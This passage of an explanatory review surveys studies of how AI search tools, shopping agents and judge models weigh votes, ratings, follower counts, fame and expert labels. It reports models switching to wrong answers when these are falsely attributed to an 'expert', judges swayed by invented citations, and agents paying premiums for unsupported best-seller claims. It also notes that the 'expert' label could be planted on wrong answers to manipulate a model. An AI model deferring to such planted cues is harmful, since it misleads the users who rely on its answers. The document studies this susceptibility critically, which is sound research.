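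Each question came from a real post, so the researchers also knew of one thread that was relevant. The tool found that thread for 36% of the questions from large communities and 43% of those from smaller ones. It was more likely to find posts with higher scores. In the large communities, the odds of retrieval rose by 24% each time the score grew by a factor of about 2.7. By that estimate, a post with a score of 1,000 has about 2.6 times the odds of a post with a score of 10.

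Relevance mattered as well. The odds roughly doubled for each standard deviation by which the original post's lead over the next-closest match in its community increased. But the tool often settled for looser matches. In a sample of 589 questions, Goyal and colleagues found that 79% of the time none of the retrieved posts was as close to the question as the original post. (That comparison is a little unfair to the other posts, because the question was a condensed version of the original.)

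### Which comments reach the answer

The researchers used a statistical model to compare the comments that the tool listed or quoted with the comments it left out from the same thread. All comments in a thread share the same topic and community, so a popular topic or a busy community can't explain the results.

Score had the strongest association with selection. The researchers measured it as a percentile, so that a comment at 0.9 outscores about 90% of its thread. An increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of selection by 2.88 (95% confidence interval 2.70 to 3.07). A comment with a 5% chance of selection would then have a chance of about 13%. The median percentile was 0.91 for comments the tool selected and 0.45 for those it did not select.

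Selected comments also appeared earlier, a median of 1.2 hours after the question, compared with 5.9 hours for the rest. Some of this gap exists because early comments have longer to collect votes, but later comments had lower odds of being selected even when the model held score constant. The hobbyist's correction would therefore be less likely to be selected, both because it has fewer votes than the early answer and because it is late.

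A correction would be even less likely to be selected if it were posted as a reply to the comment it corrects, as corrections often are. Of the comments the tool selected, 92% replied directly to the original post, compared with 53% of all comments. With score and the other features held constant, a direct reply had about twice the odds of selection of a reply to another comment.

Comments with a score of zero or below made up 5.1% of all comments but only 0.53% of those selected. Comments that Reddit flags as controversial, because they attract votes in both directions, also had lower odds of being selected. Many unpopular comments are rude or wrong, and a summary is better without them. But a correct bench test will be treated the same way if a forum full of Alder owners votes it down.

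Other results are more encouraging for the hobbyist. Comments with a link to another site had 2.25 times the odds of selection of comments without one, or about 1.6 times when the researchers looked only at direct replies to the post. A link therefore makes up for a score about three-quarters of a standard deviation lower by the first figure, and a bit less than half a standard deviation lower by the second. The researchers recorded only whether a comment had a link, so we don't know whether a link to a measurement helps more than a link to a shop.

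The tool almost never used comments that moderators, the volunteers who run each community, had marked as official. The odds of the tool using one were about 1% of the odds for other comments, and for comments pinned to the top of a thread they were about 5%. Many of these comments are probably reminders about the rules, which wouldn't help answer a user's question. But the tool would probably also skip a correction that a moderator had pinned, even though pinning is about the strongest endorsement a community can give. This also complicates the idea that the tool simply uses the most prominent comments, since pinned comments are the most prominent in a thread.

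Wording also affected the odds of selection. A one-standard-deviation increase in formality raised them by 49%, while the same increase in what the researchers call experiential voice lowered them by 21%. They measured this voice by counting first-person words, past tenses and words about feeling and perceiving. "I charged both lights and timed them" would therefore score highly, even though it describes a measurement.

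Even when the tool selects a comment from someone who ran a test, the reader may not be able to tell that they did. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the words in the quoted comments but only 0.06% of those in the answers written from them. The tool can summarize both a timed test and a hunch as "the Birch lasts longer".

### What the scores might stand for

None of this proves that Reddit Answers uses votes. Goyal and colleagues observed the system without being able to see its ranking rules or change the comments' scores. A comment that answers the question clearly will tend both to collect votes and to match the query, so a retriever that ignored scores could still select high-scoring comments.

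The researchers tested part of this explanation by repeating the analysis with only direct replies to the post, because comments deep in a thread often respond to another comment rather than to the question. The result for score hardly changed, from 2.88 to 2.86. That rules out one way relevance might explain the association, but direct replies also vary in how well they answer the question.

The audit doesn't establish a cue effect, which would require changing the scores while keeping the comments the same. It provides even less evidence of override errors, because the researchers did not compare the accuracy of comments at different vote levels. The comments at the 91st percentile may have been better than those at the 45th. If the tool does use scores, however, its selections also partly reflect luck, such as a stray early vote.

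The audit's closest measure of accuracy is a check of 2,000 individual claims from the answers. Two automated checkers looked for support in the comments the tool had cited and in other comments from the same threads. Neither checker found support for 8.7% of the claims, and at least one found none for 31.1%. The wide gap between these figures makes the true rate of unsupported claims hard to estimate. Even a supported claim can be false, because the comment supporting it may be wrong.

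Votes on Reddit probably have much less influence on general-purpose AI models. The researchers put 1,000 of their questions to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, with web search optional in one version and required in another. Only 18 of the 4,932 citations (0.4%) pointed to Reddit, while government and medical sites were much more common. When search was optional, GPT-4o-mini searched for 3.6% of the questions and GPT-5 for 20%.

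Newer models may search more often and cite different sites. Popularity may also influence these models even if they rarely cite Reddit, because the search engines they use have to rank pages, and some of the ranking signals may reflect what other people clicked or linked to. But the results for Reddit Answers don't describe AI search in general.

### Feeds that rank by engagement

People who vote on a forum are supposed to be judging the comment, but social media feeds rank posts by engagement, which includes clicks, likes, replies and shares. People may click on a post or reply to it because they think it's terrible. These feeds affect AI summaries by influencing which posts become popular enough for a search tool to find.

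*Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) models how this could push out accurate content. People in the model want to know an uncertain quantity, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Each person starts with a rough private estimate, and each news item also contains an estimate, all scattered around the truth. People tend to click on items near the top of the ranking and on items from their own side. They like or share only items close to their own view, and those with extreme views do this most.

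A click adds 1 to an item's popularity. A click followed by a like or share adds 1 + η, where η is a weight that the platform chooses. Suppose 2% of the people who click on an accurate item then like it, compared with 10% for an extreme one. If η is zero, a click adds the same amount for both. If η is 100, the average click adds 1 + 100 × 0.02 = 3 for the accurate item and 1 + 100 × 0.10 = 11 for the extreme one. The extreme item moves up the ranking, so more people see it and click on it, which moves it up further. As η increases, the items that people click on get further from the truth on average, which Germano and colleagues call "crowding out the truth".

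The model measures quality as distance from the truth, but much of the result depends on where the truth is assumed to lie. In the main analysis, it lies close to the point that separates the two sides, so extreme items are inaccurate by construction. If one side is right about something, giving more weight to likes might not do the same damage. The paper's evidence from real users concerns polarisation. After Facebook gave more weight to shares and reactions in 2018, surveys in Italy and the United States found that people who got political information online became more likely to hold extreme positions, relative to people who didn't. The surveys don't show whether what they read became less accurate.

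Germano and Gómez also helped test the feedback loop on people in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2025). The experiment involved 1,534 participants, who saw lists of ten articles about the same event from outlets across the political spectrum. Participants clicked on one article and reported whether they would like or share it, and their responses changed the ranking for the next person. Some rankings counted only clicks and were the same for everyone. Others used an η of 100 and were kept separate for left, centre and right participants.

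In the lists that counted only clicks, centrist articles rose to an average rank of 2.4. In the other lists, they fell to 3.9 for participants on the left and 5.5 for those on the right. Clicks on extreme articles from a participant's own side were about 20% higher.

The experiment changed the weight on likes and the personalisation together, so it can't separate their effects, though personalisation mattered more in the researchers' simulations. It also produced only three rankings per topic under each system, too few for a significance test that treats each ranking as one observation, although the differences held up when the researchers grouped clicks into blocks of 10 to 50. Finally, it measured the political position of what people clicked on, and an article's political position doesn't establish whether it is accurate.

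The participants saw no like or share counts. In a separate experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues that showed the counts, high counts attracted clicks, so a feed that ranks by engagement and also displays it might have a stronger feedback loop.

Audits of real feeds compare what a platform's algorithm shows people with what they would see in chronological order. In an early audit, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023) found that Twitter's algorithm showed tweets with no likes about 88% less than the baseline. The audit measured only exposure. The lack of likes may have reduced exposure, but reduced exposure may also have kept tweets from getting likes, because the researchers calculated engagement weeks after publication.

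Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023; final version 2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, went further by asking users what they thought of the tweets. The study collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users in February 2023, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Users then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24) than the most recent ones.

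Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets to the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Users' stated preferences are a better measure of quality than their clicks, but they don't measure accuracy. When Milli and colleagues reranked the tweets by these preferences, hostility fell, but mostly towards the user's own side. A system that gave people the political content they asked for might also hide unwelcome corrections.

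A more recent audit suggests that replies may be a problem. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their personal values, and used a language model to label the values in the posts they could have seen. Users' values correlated at 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with those in posts the algorithm promoted. Again, this measures whether posts fit people's values, which may have nothing to do with whether the posts are true.

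Epstein and colleagues think the mismatch may arise because people reply to posts they object to. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If X still ranks posts similarly, people who reply to a false post to correct it may help it spread and make it easier for an engagement-based search tool to find. The researchers haven't tested the mechanism causally, and their data on what users did after seeing posts include only 961 reactions from 149 people.

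## How models respond to likes, ratings and follower counts

A post given to a language model may include like counts, star ratings or follower counts, which the model processes as text along with the rest of the page. The simplest way to test their effect is to give the model the same content with and without them.

### Showing and hiding the counts

*LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* compared rankings with and without platform metadata, using 10,000 Twitter/X posts divided into 100 pools of 100. GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were asked to pick the top ten posts from each pool. In one version, the models saw only the text. In another, a line under each post also gave its date and its numbers of likes and retweets.

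When likes were hidden from the models, a post's like count explained 0.3% of the variance in whether they picked it (an R² of 0.003), compared with 2.3% when likes were visible.

R² is bound to be low in a task like this, so a small value doesn't mean that likes have a negligible effect. Suppose 20 posts in a pool have likes and 80 have none, and the model picks four of the 20 and six of the 80. A post with likes then has a 20% chance of being picked, compared with 7.5% for a post without them. Likes explain less than 3% of the variance in this example, because the model rejects most of the liked posts and gives most of its ten places to posts without likes. In the real data, at least half the posts had no likes, so the counts couldn't help the models choose among those. Even a post's topic, the strongest predictor, explained only about 4%.

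The posts that the models picked averaged 2.8 likes when like counts were hidden and 7.8 when they were visible. The average across the whole dataset was 1.18, so the picked posts, which made up a tenth of the dataset, held about 24% of all likes in the first case and 66% in the second. A few very popular posts may account for much of the increase, but a system that ranks posts this way would still direct most attention to posts that already had some.

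Showing likes and retweets also favored authors with large audiences. The average author of a chosen post had 57,000 followers when the models received only text and 116,000 when they also received likes and retweets, although neither version included follower counts. Popular accounts get more likes, so hiding follower counts does little to reduce their advantage if likes remain visible.

Some of this use of metadata is what the user asked for. Two of the study's six instructions asked for posts that would go viral or get the most engagement, and past likes are relevant to both. But the models also used the metadata when the instruction was only "Rank these posts." Under these three instructions, metadata about posts and authors accounted for 45% to 58% of the demographic skew among the chosen authors, more than the text did.

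The study didn't measure whether the posts were true or well supported, so it shows a cue effect but can't show override errors. The closest proxy for evidence in the data is a link to another site. The presence of a link explained 0.9% of the variance in selection when the models were given only the text, and 0.5% when they were also given the metadata. This drop is weak evidence that the counts drew the models away from sourced posts, though a link can also lead to something other than a source, such as a shop.

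Hiding the counts doesn't make a model's ranking neutral. In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) gave three models only the text of posts from Twitter/X, Bluesky and Reddit. The models favoured more polarised posts under nearly every instruction, including a plain request to rank the posts.

### An odds ratio of 102

*Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (Peng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) simulated Weibo with 558 users, all controlled by the same small model, Qwen-8B. Each simulated user saw a set of posts with their current counts and could read, like, repost or quote them. These reactions changed the counts that later users saw.

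Popularity had an odds ratio of 101.87, meaning that a one-unit increase in the logarithm of a post's earlier likes and reshares multiplied the odds that a user engaged with the post, rather than only reading it, by about 102. If the logarithm is natural, one unit is a 2.7-fold increase in the count, and doubling the count would multiply the odds by about 25. If it is base ten, one unit is a tenfold increase, and doubling the count would multiply the odds by about 4. The probability of engagement rises by a smaller factor than the odds. In this model, it was 5.8% for a post with a popularity score of zero and 86% for a post with a score of one, which is about 15 times as high.

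The figure also applies to only one of the 12 conditions, in which users saw about seven posts at a time and the prompt included nothing about what other users usually did. The paper's other coefficients imply ratios from about 19 to about 3,000. The highest is for a condition in which users saw about 33 posts at a time and the prompt described reposting as normal.

A more serious problem is that Peng and colleagues didn't randomise the counts. Every simulated user ran on the same model, so a post that appealed to the first few would probably have appealed to the rest even if the counts had been hidden. The experiment with human voters avoided this problem by giving up-votes to comments at random. Peng and colleagues' results are consistent with the simulated users copying each other, but we can't tell how much of the engagement was copying.

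### What shopping agents do with ratings

Experiments on shopping agents do randomise ratings and review counts. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) used a mock online shop called ACES that displays eight products in two rows. For each of eight product categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines, the researchers created 500 versions of the page, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and badges. They then asked three models to buy something suitable for a typical person.

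The table shows what would happen to a product that a model otherwise picks 10% of the time. The row for reviews follows from the paper's coefficients.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating rises by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Number of reviews doubles | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Gets an "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
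| Gets a "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

The three models weighed ratings against review counts in similar proportions. For each, an extra 0.1 stars counted about as much as tripling the number of reviews. They differed much more in their response to the "Overall Pick" badge. The platform assigns this badge without giving reasons, so it is closer to an authority label than to a count.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on a simpler task. Each agent had two similar products open in separate browser tabs and had to put the better one in the cart. For 14 of the models, the higher rating raised a product's chance of being chosen by more than 30 percentage points, and for o4 Mini the increase was 81 points. Among 30 people who chose between the same products, the increase was 5 points and not statistically significant.

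Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are far more susceptible than people, but their comparison may overstate the difference. People have different tastes, so their preferences can cancel out, and the average effect of any single attribute will be small. A model that applies the same rule every time will show a large effect even if the rule is sensible.

The researchers also added one of ten messages to a product's page. Some were popularity claims, such as "This product is a best seller!", and others concerned discounts, scarcity or expert recommendations. When two products had the same rating but different prices, the messages raised GPT-5's probability of choosing a product by an average of 22 percentage points. When the prices were also equal, the increase was 53 points. For the reasoning model o3, the corresponding increases were 19 and 48 points. These models seem to use such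 messages mostly to break ties. The best-seller claim had the third-largest effect of the ten, behind an endorsement from the review site Wirecutter and an offer of two for the price of one.

Ratings also stood out in Sabbah and Acar (2026), in *Research: Traditional Marketing Doesn't Work on AI Shopping Agents*. They tested eight promotional tactics on four models, and only product ratings consistently influenced the models much as they influence human buyers. Scarcity messages and crossed-out prices had inconsistent or negative effects. According to Bazaarvoice's *Why AI agents trust reviews*, the experiment included more than 16,000 simulated choices, and the models were GPT-5, GPT-4.1-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5. (Bazaarvoice sells review services to retailers, so it has an interest in this result.)

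*A Cue's Hidden Price* measures the effect of sales claims in money. The study adds a claim to one of two matched products, then raises that product's price until the model chooses it only half the time. For GPT-4o and headphones, "A popular choice." offset a price increase of 0.7%, and a claim of 1,000 customers offset 1.3%. Calling the product a best-seller with 10,000 customers offset 12.9%, and calling it the number one best-seller with 100,000 customers offset 21.4%. The jump can't be attributed to the numbers alone, because the two stronger claims also added the word "best-selling".

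At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the 10,000-customer claim every time, so a test that used only equal prices would have missed how much stronger the last claim was. For Claude Sonnet, the same two claims offset price differences of only 1.8% and 8.0%. That doesn't necessarily mean it gave the claims less weight, since a model that gives more weight to price will switch to the cheaper product at a smaller price difference.

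All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and updates can change the results. Allouah and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference shifted from products in the bottom row to those in the top row when Google replaced the preview with the official release.

### Whether following ratings is a mistake

In one of Allouah and colleagues' tests, models made the mistake of ignoring a rating. All the products on the page were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher, so it was the best choice even though its advantage was tiny. GPT-4.1 chose a different product about 15% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 about 29% and GPT-4o about 72%.

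If two products differ only in their ratings, even weak evidence is a good enough reason to choose the higher-rated one every time, so a model's consistency in doing so isn't evidence of bias. An agent that chose it 81 percentage points more often than the alternative might still have an accurate estimate of how weak that evidence is. To find out whether a model gives ratings too much weight, we have to measure how much it will give up in other qualities to get a higher rating.

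A small difference between two products' average ratings can be almost worthless as evidence when there are few reviews, but strong evidence when there are many. Suppose the Alder light has 4.6 stars and the Birch light has 4.5, the reviews are honest and independent, and individual reviews have a standard deviation of 1.2 stars. If each light has ten reviews, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.54 stars, and the chance that buyers really do like the Alder more is about 57% (assuming no prior expectations). With 1,000 reviews each, the standard error is 0.054 stars and the chance is about 97%.

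We don't know whether shopping agents give a rating more weight when it is based on more reviews. The equation that Allouah and colleagues fitted to the agents' choices gives an extra 0.1 stars the same value whether a product has ten reviews or 10,000. Because they varied ratings and review counts at random, their data could in principle be used to answer the question, but only with an equation in which the value of a rating can depend on the number of reviews.

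By the same equation, GPT-4.1 would be just as likely to choose a product if its price rose by 67% and its rating by 0.1 stars. The equivalent price increase was about a third for Claude Sonnet 4 and about a quarter for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Few people would probably pay $1,000 instead of $600 for a washing machine because it has 4.6 stars rather than 4.5, so GPT-4.1 seems to have given ratings too much weight. However, these figures are averages over all eight categories, and the 67% increase may be larger than the price changes that the researchers tested.

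Models should also consider how large a difference in price or rating is, but Cherep and colleagues found that large differences swayed them little more than small ones. We'd expect this from a simple rule such as "choose the higher-rated product", which works poorly when one product is rated slightly higher but costs much more. In Allouah and colleagues' simpler tests, by contrast, models made fewer mistakes when the gap in rating was larger. However, a larger gap in those tests only made the right answer easier to notice.

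Ratings may also measure the wrong thing. Cherep and colleagues note that they often correlate poorly with objective measures of quality. A bicycle light can earn five stars for its looks and quick delivery, but someone who wants to know how long it runs on one charge would be better off with the hobbyist's bench test. An agent that knows what its user cares about can adjust how much weight it gives ratings. When Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user didn't put much stock in other customers' opinions, ratings lost most of their influence and prices gained some. The effect of the instructions was closer to all-or-nothing than gradual, so a user who wanted ratings to count a little less might find that they hardly counted at all.

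The models' response to best-seller claims is harder to defend than their response to ratings. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, both products had the same rating and number of ratings, and the only sign that one had sold more was a sentence in the seller's description. If sellers of poor products are just as likely to write such a sentence, it has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a premium of 13% or 21% is far too much. However, the experiment stipulated that the claims were true, and real sales figures might well be evidence of quality. *A Cue's Hidden Price* says that its measure shows influence but doesn't by itself show an irrational bias.

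### Two findings on follower counts

A follower count is weaker evidence about a claim than a rating is about a product, because most followers have never judged that particular claim. Two papers from 2026 tested whether models use follower counts anyway, and got different results.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) two tables that disagreed about an invented person, organisation or other subject, such as by giving different dates of birth. They first recorded how likely each model was to choose each answer when the tables had no source. They then attributed the tables to two invented newspapers with different circulations, or to two invented social media users with different follower counts, and measured how the probabilities changed. All 13 models tended to favour the source with the larger audience.

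*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models by replacing the names of news outlets with credentials such as follower counts. It asked the models which source, or which of two stories with the same content, had higher journalistic standards. Some models favoured sources with more followers, and others favoured sources with fewer. GPT-4.1-Mini appeared to favour sources with fewer followers when asked about the sources directly, but sources with more followers when choosing between stories.

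The difference in the questions probably explains much of this. If two tables disagree about a date of birth and nothing else distinguishes them, a larger audience is some reason to favor one, because people may have noticed and corrected the larger newspaper's mistakes. Audience size is less informative about journalistic standards, since many outlets attract huge audiences with gossip. A model that associates a large following with lower standards isn't necessarily irrational, although Khan and colleagues count only a preference for more followers as rational.

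The two papers also measured different things. Schuster and colleagues measured shifts in probability, which can reveal a preference too weak to change the model's answer. Khan and colleagues counted choices and compared the resulting rankings with a ranking by number of followers, a method that could easily miss such a preference. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B appear in both papers, so running both tasks on those two models would show how much of the disagreement comes from the task.

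Some credentials gave mixed results in Khan and colleagues' experiments, but all the models favoured academic venues with a higher H5-index, which measures how often other researchers cite a venue's recent papers. The models often treated an outlet described as "established in" a certain year differently from one described by its age, even though the two descriptions contain the same information. This suggests that some of the inconsistency comes from wording and has little to do with what the models infer about the source.

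Both papers also found that a model's answers about what it trusts don't reliably predict what it does. Schuster and colleagues asked 13 models which of two sources was more credible, then compared the answers with the models' choices between conflicting tables. They did this for 15 kinds of contrast, which gave 195 cases. In 38 of them, the model had a significant preference for one side of the contrast when asked and for the other when choosing.

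Follower counts hardly mattered when models had actual posts to judge. In the experiment with 10,000 tweets, follower counts explained 0.4% of the variance, and showing author information without likes raised that only to 0.6%. Followers may matter mostly when a model has little other information, as in Schuster and colleagues' tables.

None of these experiments sets a popular claim against a verified one. The tweets had no accuracy ratings, the shopping tasks had no right answer apart from a few simple tests, and Schuster and colleagues invented their facts so that neither answer would be true. Experiments that tell a model which answer a majority chose have known correct answers, but a majority vote is a different cue from likes on a post.

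The missing experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers would show a model a forum post that says the Alder lasts longer and a page that reports a bench test in favour of the Birch, and assign their like counts at random. Sometimes the post would have 1,000 likes and the test 12, and sometimes the reverse. The popular claim would also have to be right in a realistic share of cases.

### Well-known wrong answers

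Models can also favour well-known options when no popularity figures are shown. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* measured this by keeping each multiple-choice question and its correct answer the same while changing the three wrong options. The wrong options were all better known than the correct answer in one version, all less well known in another, and picked at random in a third.

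In the paper, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a small open-weight model, chose one of the two best-known options 66% of the time when all the wrong options were better known than the right one. A model choosing at random would do so 50% of the time. Yet it answered 31.1% of these questions correctly, almost the same as when the wrong options were picked at random (31.2%). Fame seems to have changed which wrong answer it gave without making it wrong more often.

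Larger models started with higher accuracy, so they had more correct answers to lose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 67.3% of questions correctly when the wrong options were obscure and 58.7% when they were famous. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 64.6% to 55.4%. Each model had a net loss of about nine correct answers per 100 questions, even though the questions and correct answers were the same in both versions. Some of the famous wrong options may also have been more plausible than the obscure ones, but how well known an option was correlated only weakly with GPT-4o's rating of its plausibility.

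Results for other small models were more mixed. Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B did slightly better with three famous wrong options than with three obscure ones. The researchers suggest that some famous names have so little to do with the question that they are easy to rule out. When the options included one very famous wrong answer and two moderately well-known ones, these three models and DeepSeek-V2-Lite scored 3 to 6 points lower than with random options.

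Some of the paper's other figures are less informative than they look. When all the wrong options were famous, DeepSeek-V2-Lite's correctness correlated at −0.89 with the popularity of the option it chose. But the correct option in that version was always the least known, so even a model that guessed would show a strong negative correlation. The paper also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose from the more popular half of the options 50.5% of the time in this version. Both of those options were wrong, so that figure is incompatible with an accuracy of 58.7%. The accuracy figures don't depend on this measure, but the inconsistency is a reason to be cautious about the 66% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

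In another test, the correct option was always "None of the above". Models chose it 11% of the time, the best-known name 34% of the time, and two little-known names the remaining 55%, or about 27% each. The models favoured the best-known name, but most of their errors came from a general tendency to choose a name instead of rejecting them all.

This preference probably comes from training. Well-known people and products appear more often in the text that language models learn from, and earlier studies found that models recall facts about them more accurately. The benchmark measures fame by Wikipedia page views, which reflect what people read and only indirectly what a model saw in training. Page views had an average correlation of 0.70 with signs of familiarity in the models themselves. This supports the explanation, but nobody in this study tested it by changing a model's training data.

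A model that is unsure should give some weight to a name's familiarity if well-known answers are right more often than obscure ones in the questions people actually ask. The benchmark can't be used to check whether they are, because the fame of its wrong options was chosen by design. In an AI search tool, the danger is that this preference may remain when the page contains better evidence. If the Alder is a famous brand and the Birch isn't, a model might favour the Alder before reading anything, and then need stronger bench test results than it should to change its answer. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a small model on texts that differ only in how often each brand appears, then show both copies the same bench test.

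## How models respond to expert labels and source names

A claim can also come with a well-known name as its source. A forum comment may begin "A lighting engineer told me the Alder lasts longer", and a search result may show the web address of a respected magazine. Neither contains a measurement, so the reader, human or machine, has to guess that somebody competent looked at the evidence.

The value of that guess depends on how often experts are right and how often the label "expert" is true. If engineers who comment on bicycle lights are right 90% of the time, an engineer's verdict has a likelihood ratio of 9, compared with 19 for the bench test. But the comment contains only the word "engineer", which anyone can type. If half the people who cite an engineer invented one and picked a light by tossing a coin, such comments name the better light 70% of the time, and the ratio drops to 2.3.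 A model therefore needs to estimate both rates, and the page it is reading seldom helps with either.

### Invented citations

Some early evidence comes from judge models, which grade other models' answers. In *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), Ye, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 add a fake citation to one of two answers, such as a page number in a book that doesn't exist, and checked whether the judge changed its choice. Six judges kept their choice in 66% to 87% of cases.

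The fake citation's effect is smaller than it sounds, because the judges' verdicts also vary when nothing has changed. Given the same comparison twice, they gave the same verdict 86% to 93% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo was nearly as consistent with the fake citation (84.6%) as without it (85.6%), while ChatGPT's consistency fell from 90.6% to 66.2%. Invented books and quotations swayed the judges more than invented web addresses did.

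Ye and colleagues also told the judges that 90% of people preferred one of the answers, and this influenced four of the six judges more than a fake citation did. The two effects aren't directly comparable, because the 90% claim was in the judge's instructions and the citation was inside an answer. A judge might reasonably give its instructions more weight.

### One wrong answer, several names behind it

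*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* compares the labels more directly, by attaching different ones to the same wrong option. Its measure has an unwieldy name, the neutral-conditioned misleading cue adoption rate, but it is simply the rate of override errors:

switch rate = (right without the cue, then picks the named wrong option) / (right without the cue, then gives any valid answer)

Across 220,000 outputs from four models, the switch rate was 41.1% when "a subject expert" had supposedly chosen the wrong option and 12.5% when "most people who saw this question" had chosen it.

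| Who supposedly chose the wrong option | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subject expert | 37.0% | 17.0% | 66.0% | 37.0% |
| Most people | 12.9% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 20.4% |
| Another AI assistant | 1.3% | 7.0% | 11.1% | 18.1% |
| A student | 5.4% | 7.4% | 14.5% | 34.7% |
| A source that is right 90% of the time | 20.3% | 9.6% | 58.6% | 25.9% |
| A source that is right 20% of the time | 2.6% | 7.4% | 1.3% | 27.3% |

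The word "expert" alone influenced all four models more than a stated accuracy of 90%. Claude and Gemma still responded to the stated accuracy, but Qwen followed a source that was right 20% of the time as readily as one that was right 90% of the time.

The smaller numbers in the table may not mean much, because the audit doesn't report how often a model switched to the same wrong option after a filler sentence that named nobody. GPT-5.4's rates for the AI assistant, the student and the 20% source all lie between 7.0% and 7.4%, so perhaps any sentence that names an option moves the model about that often. The gap between experts and majorities is too large for this to explain.

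The published confidence intervals are also much wider than they should be. Their width fits a sample of 200 to 300 questions per model and cue, but 5,000 questions with accuracy near 50% should leave more than 2,000. The paper doesn't give the counts, so the reason for the discrepancy is unclear. The gap between the expert and majority rates would be convincing with either sample size.

Four of the five language settings are Indian languages, so the pooled figures may overstate the problem for English. Averaged over the expert, majority, AI and student cues, Claude's switch rate was 3.8% in English and 24.0% in Tamil. GPT-5.4 fit this pattern less well, switching more often in English (11.2%) than in Hindi (5.2%). The questions differ between languages, so language itself may not be the cause. Difficulty probably matters too. The switch rate was 6.6% on English questions that the other three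 models all got right and 27.8% on those they all got wrong.

### When following the expert is the right choice

Switching to the expert's answer on hard questions may be sensible. The four models were right only 49% of the time without a cue, and a real subject expert would presumably do better. The prompt did not indicate that the expert was invented.

The audit also included cues that named the correct answer, and these make a rough calculation possible. Accuracy was 84.9% when the expert was right, 30.0% when the expert was wrong and 49.9% with the filler sentence. If experts are right a fraction q of the time, the models' accuracy with an expert cue is

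84.9q + 30.0(1 − q)

which exceeds 49.9 once q is above 36%. With experts who are right 90% of the time, the models would score about 79%. They would do better still by copying the expert every time. By this standard the models defer too little, and GPT-5.4, which looks the most robust in the table, might be the worst offender.

I would be cautious about this, since the audit drew its wrong options at random, and a real expert's mistakes are probably more plausible and tempting. Someone trying to manipulate a model could also attach the "expert" label only to wrong answers. The 41.1% is best read as a measure of how strongly the word "expert" influences models, and whether that influence is too strong depends on who can apply the label.

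### Experts, friends and other models

*Who Do LLMs Trust?* compares experts with other language models as sources. Four models answered 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three datasets, on reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgement. The prompt included an answer attributed to every member of a group of one, three, five or nine friends, experts or language models. A virtual coin toss decided whether that answer was right.

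When nine experts gave the wrong answer to a reading question, the tested models gave it too 36.5% of the time, compared with 16.0% when nine language models gave it. The figures were 39.0% and 15.5% for reasoning questions, and 63.9% and 38.7% for moral questions. Friends had about as much influence as language models.

Unlike the audit's switch rate, these figures include questions that the models would have got wrong anyway. Without any cue, the models got 10% to 12% of reading questions wrong. Cues citing nine language models raised that error rate by about five percentage points, and cues citing nine experts raised it by about 25.

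For Llama 3.3 70B only, the researchers also recorded the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on reading questions, which puts the labels on the same scale as the bench test. Nine mistaken experts shifted the log-odds towards their answer by an average of 7.97, nine language models by 3.70 and nine friends by 2.31. If these are natural logarithms, the likelihood ratios are about 2,900, 40 and 10. Nine independent people who were each right 71% of the time would give a ratio of about 2,900.

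A single expert carried more weight than that suggests. When one unnamed expert and one language model disagreed and the expert was wrong, Llama shifted towards the expert by 2.98, a ratio of about 20. This is about as much weight as the hobbyist's bench test deserves.

A single expert rarely changed the models' final answer, because the models usually started out confident. When a human expert and another language model disagreed, the models changed their answer on about 7% of reading questions, and 91% of those changes were towards the expert's answer. When the human was a friend instead of an expert, the models changed their answer less often, and 60% of the changes were towards the other language model's answer.

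The endorser's level of expertise also matters. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 models on mathematics, law and medicine, with endorsements from people at four levels of expertise. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3% of the questions in one medical dataset correctly without an endorsement. A board-certified physician's wrong endorsement lowered its accuracy by 35.6 percentage points, while a first-year medical student's lowered it by 1.9. The physician's correct endorsement raised it by 38.1 points. For this model, the physician's endorsement improves accuracy on average if physicians are right more than 48% of the time.

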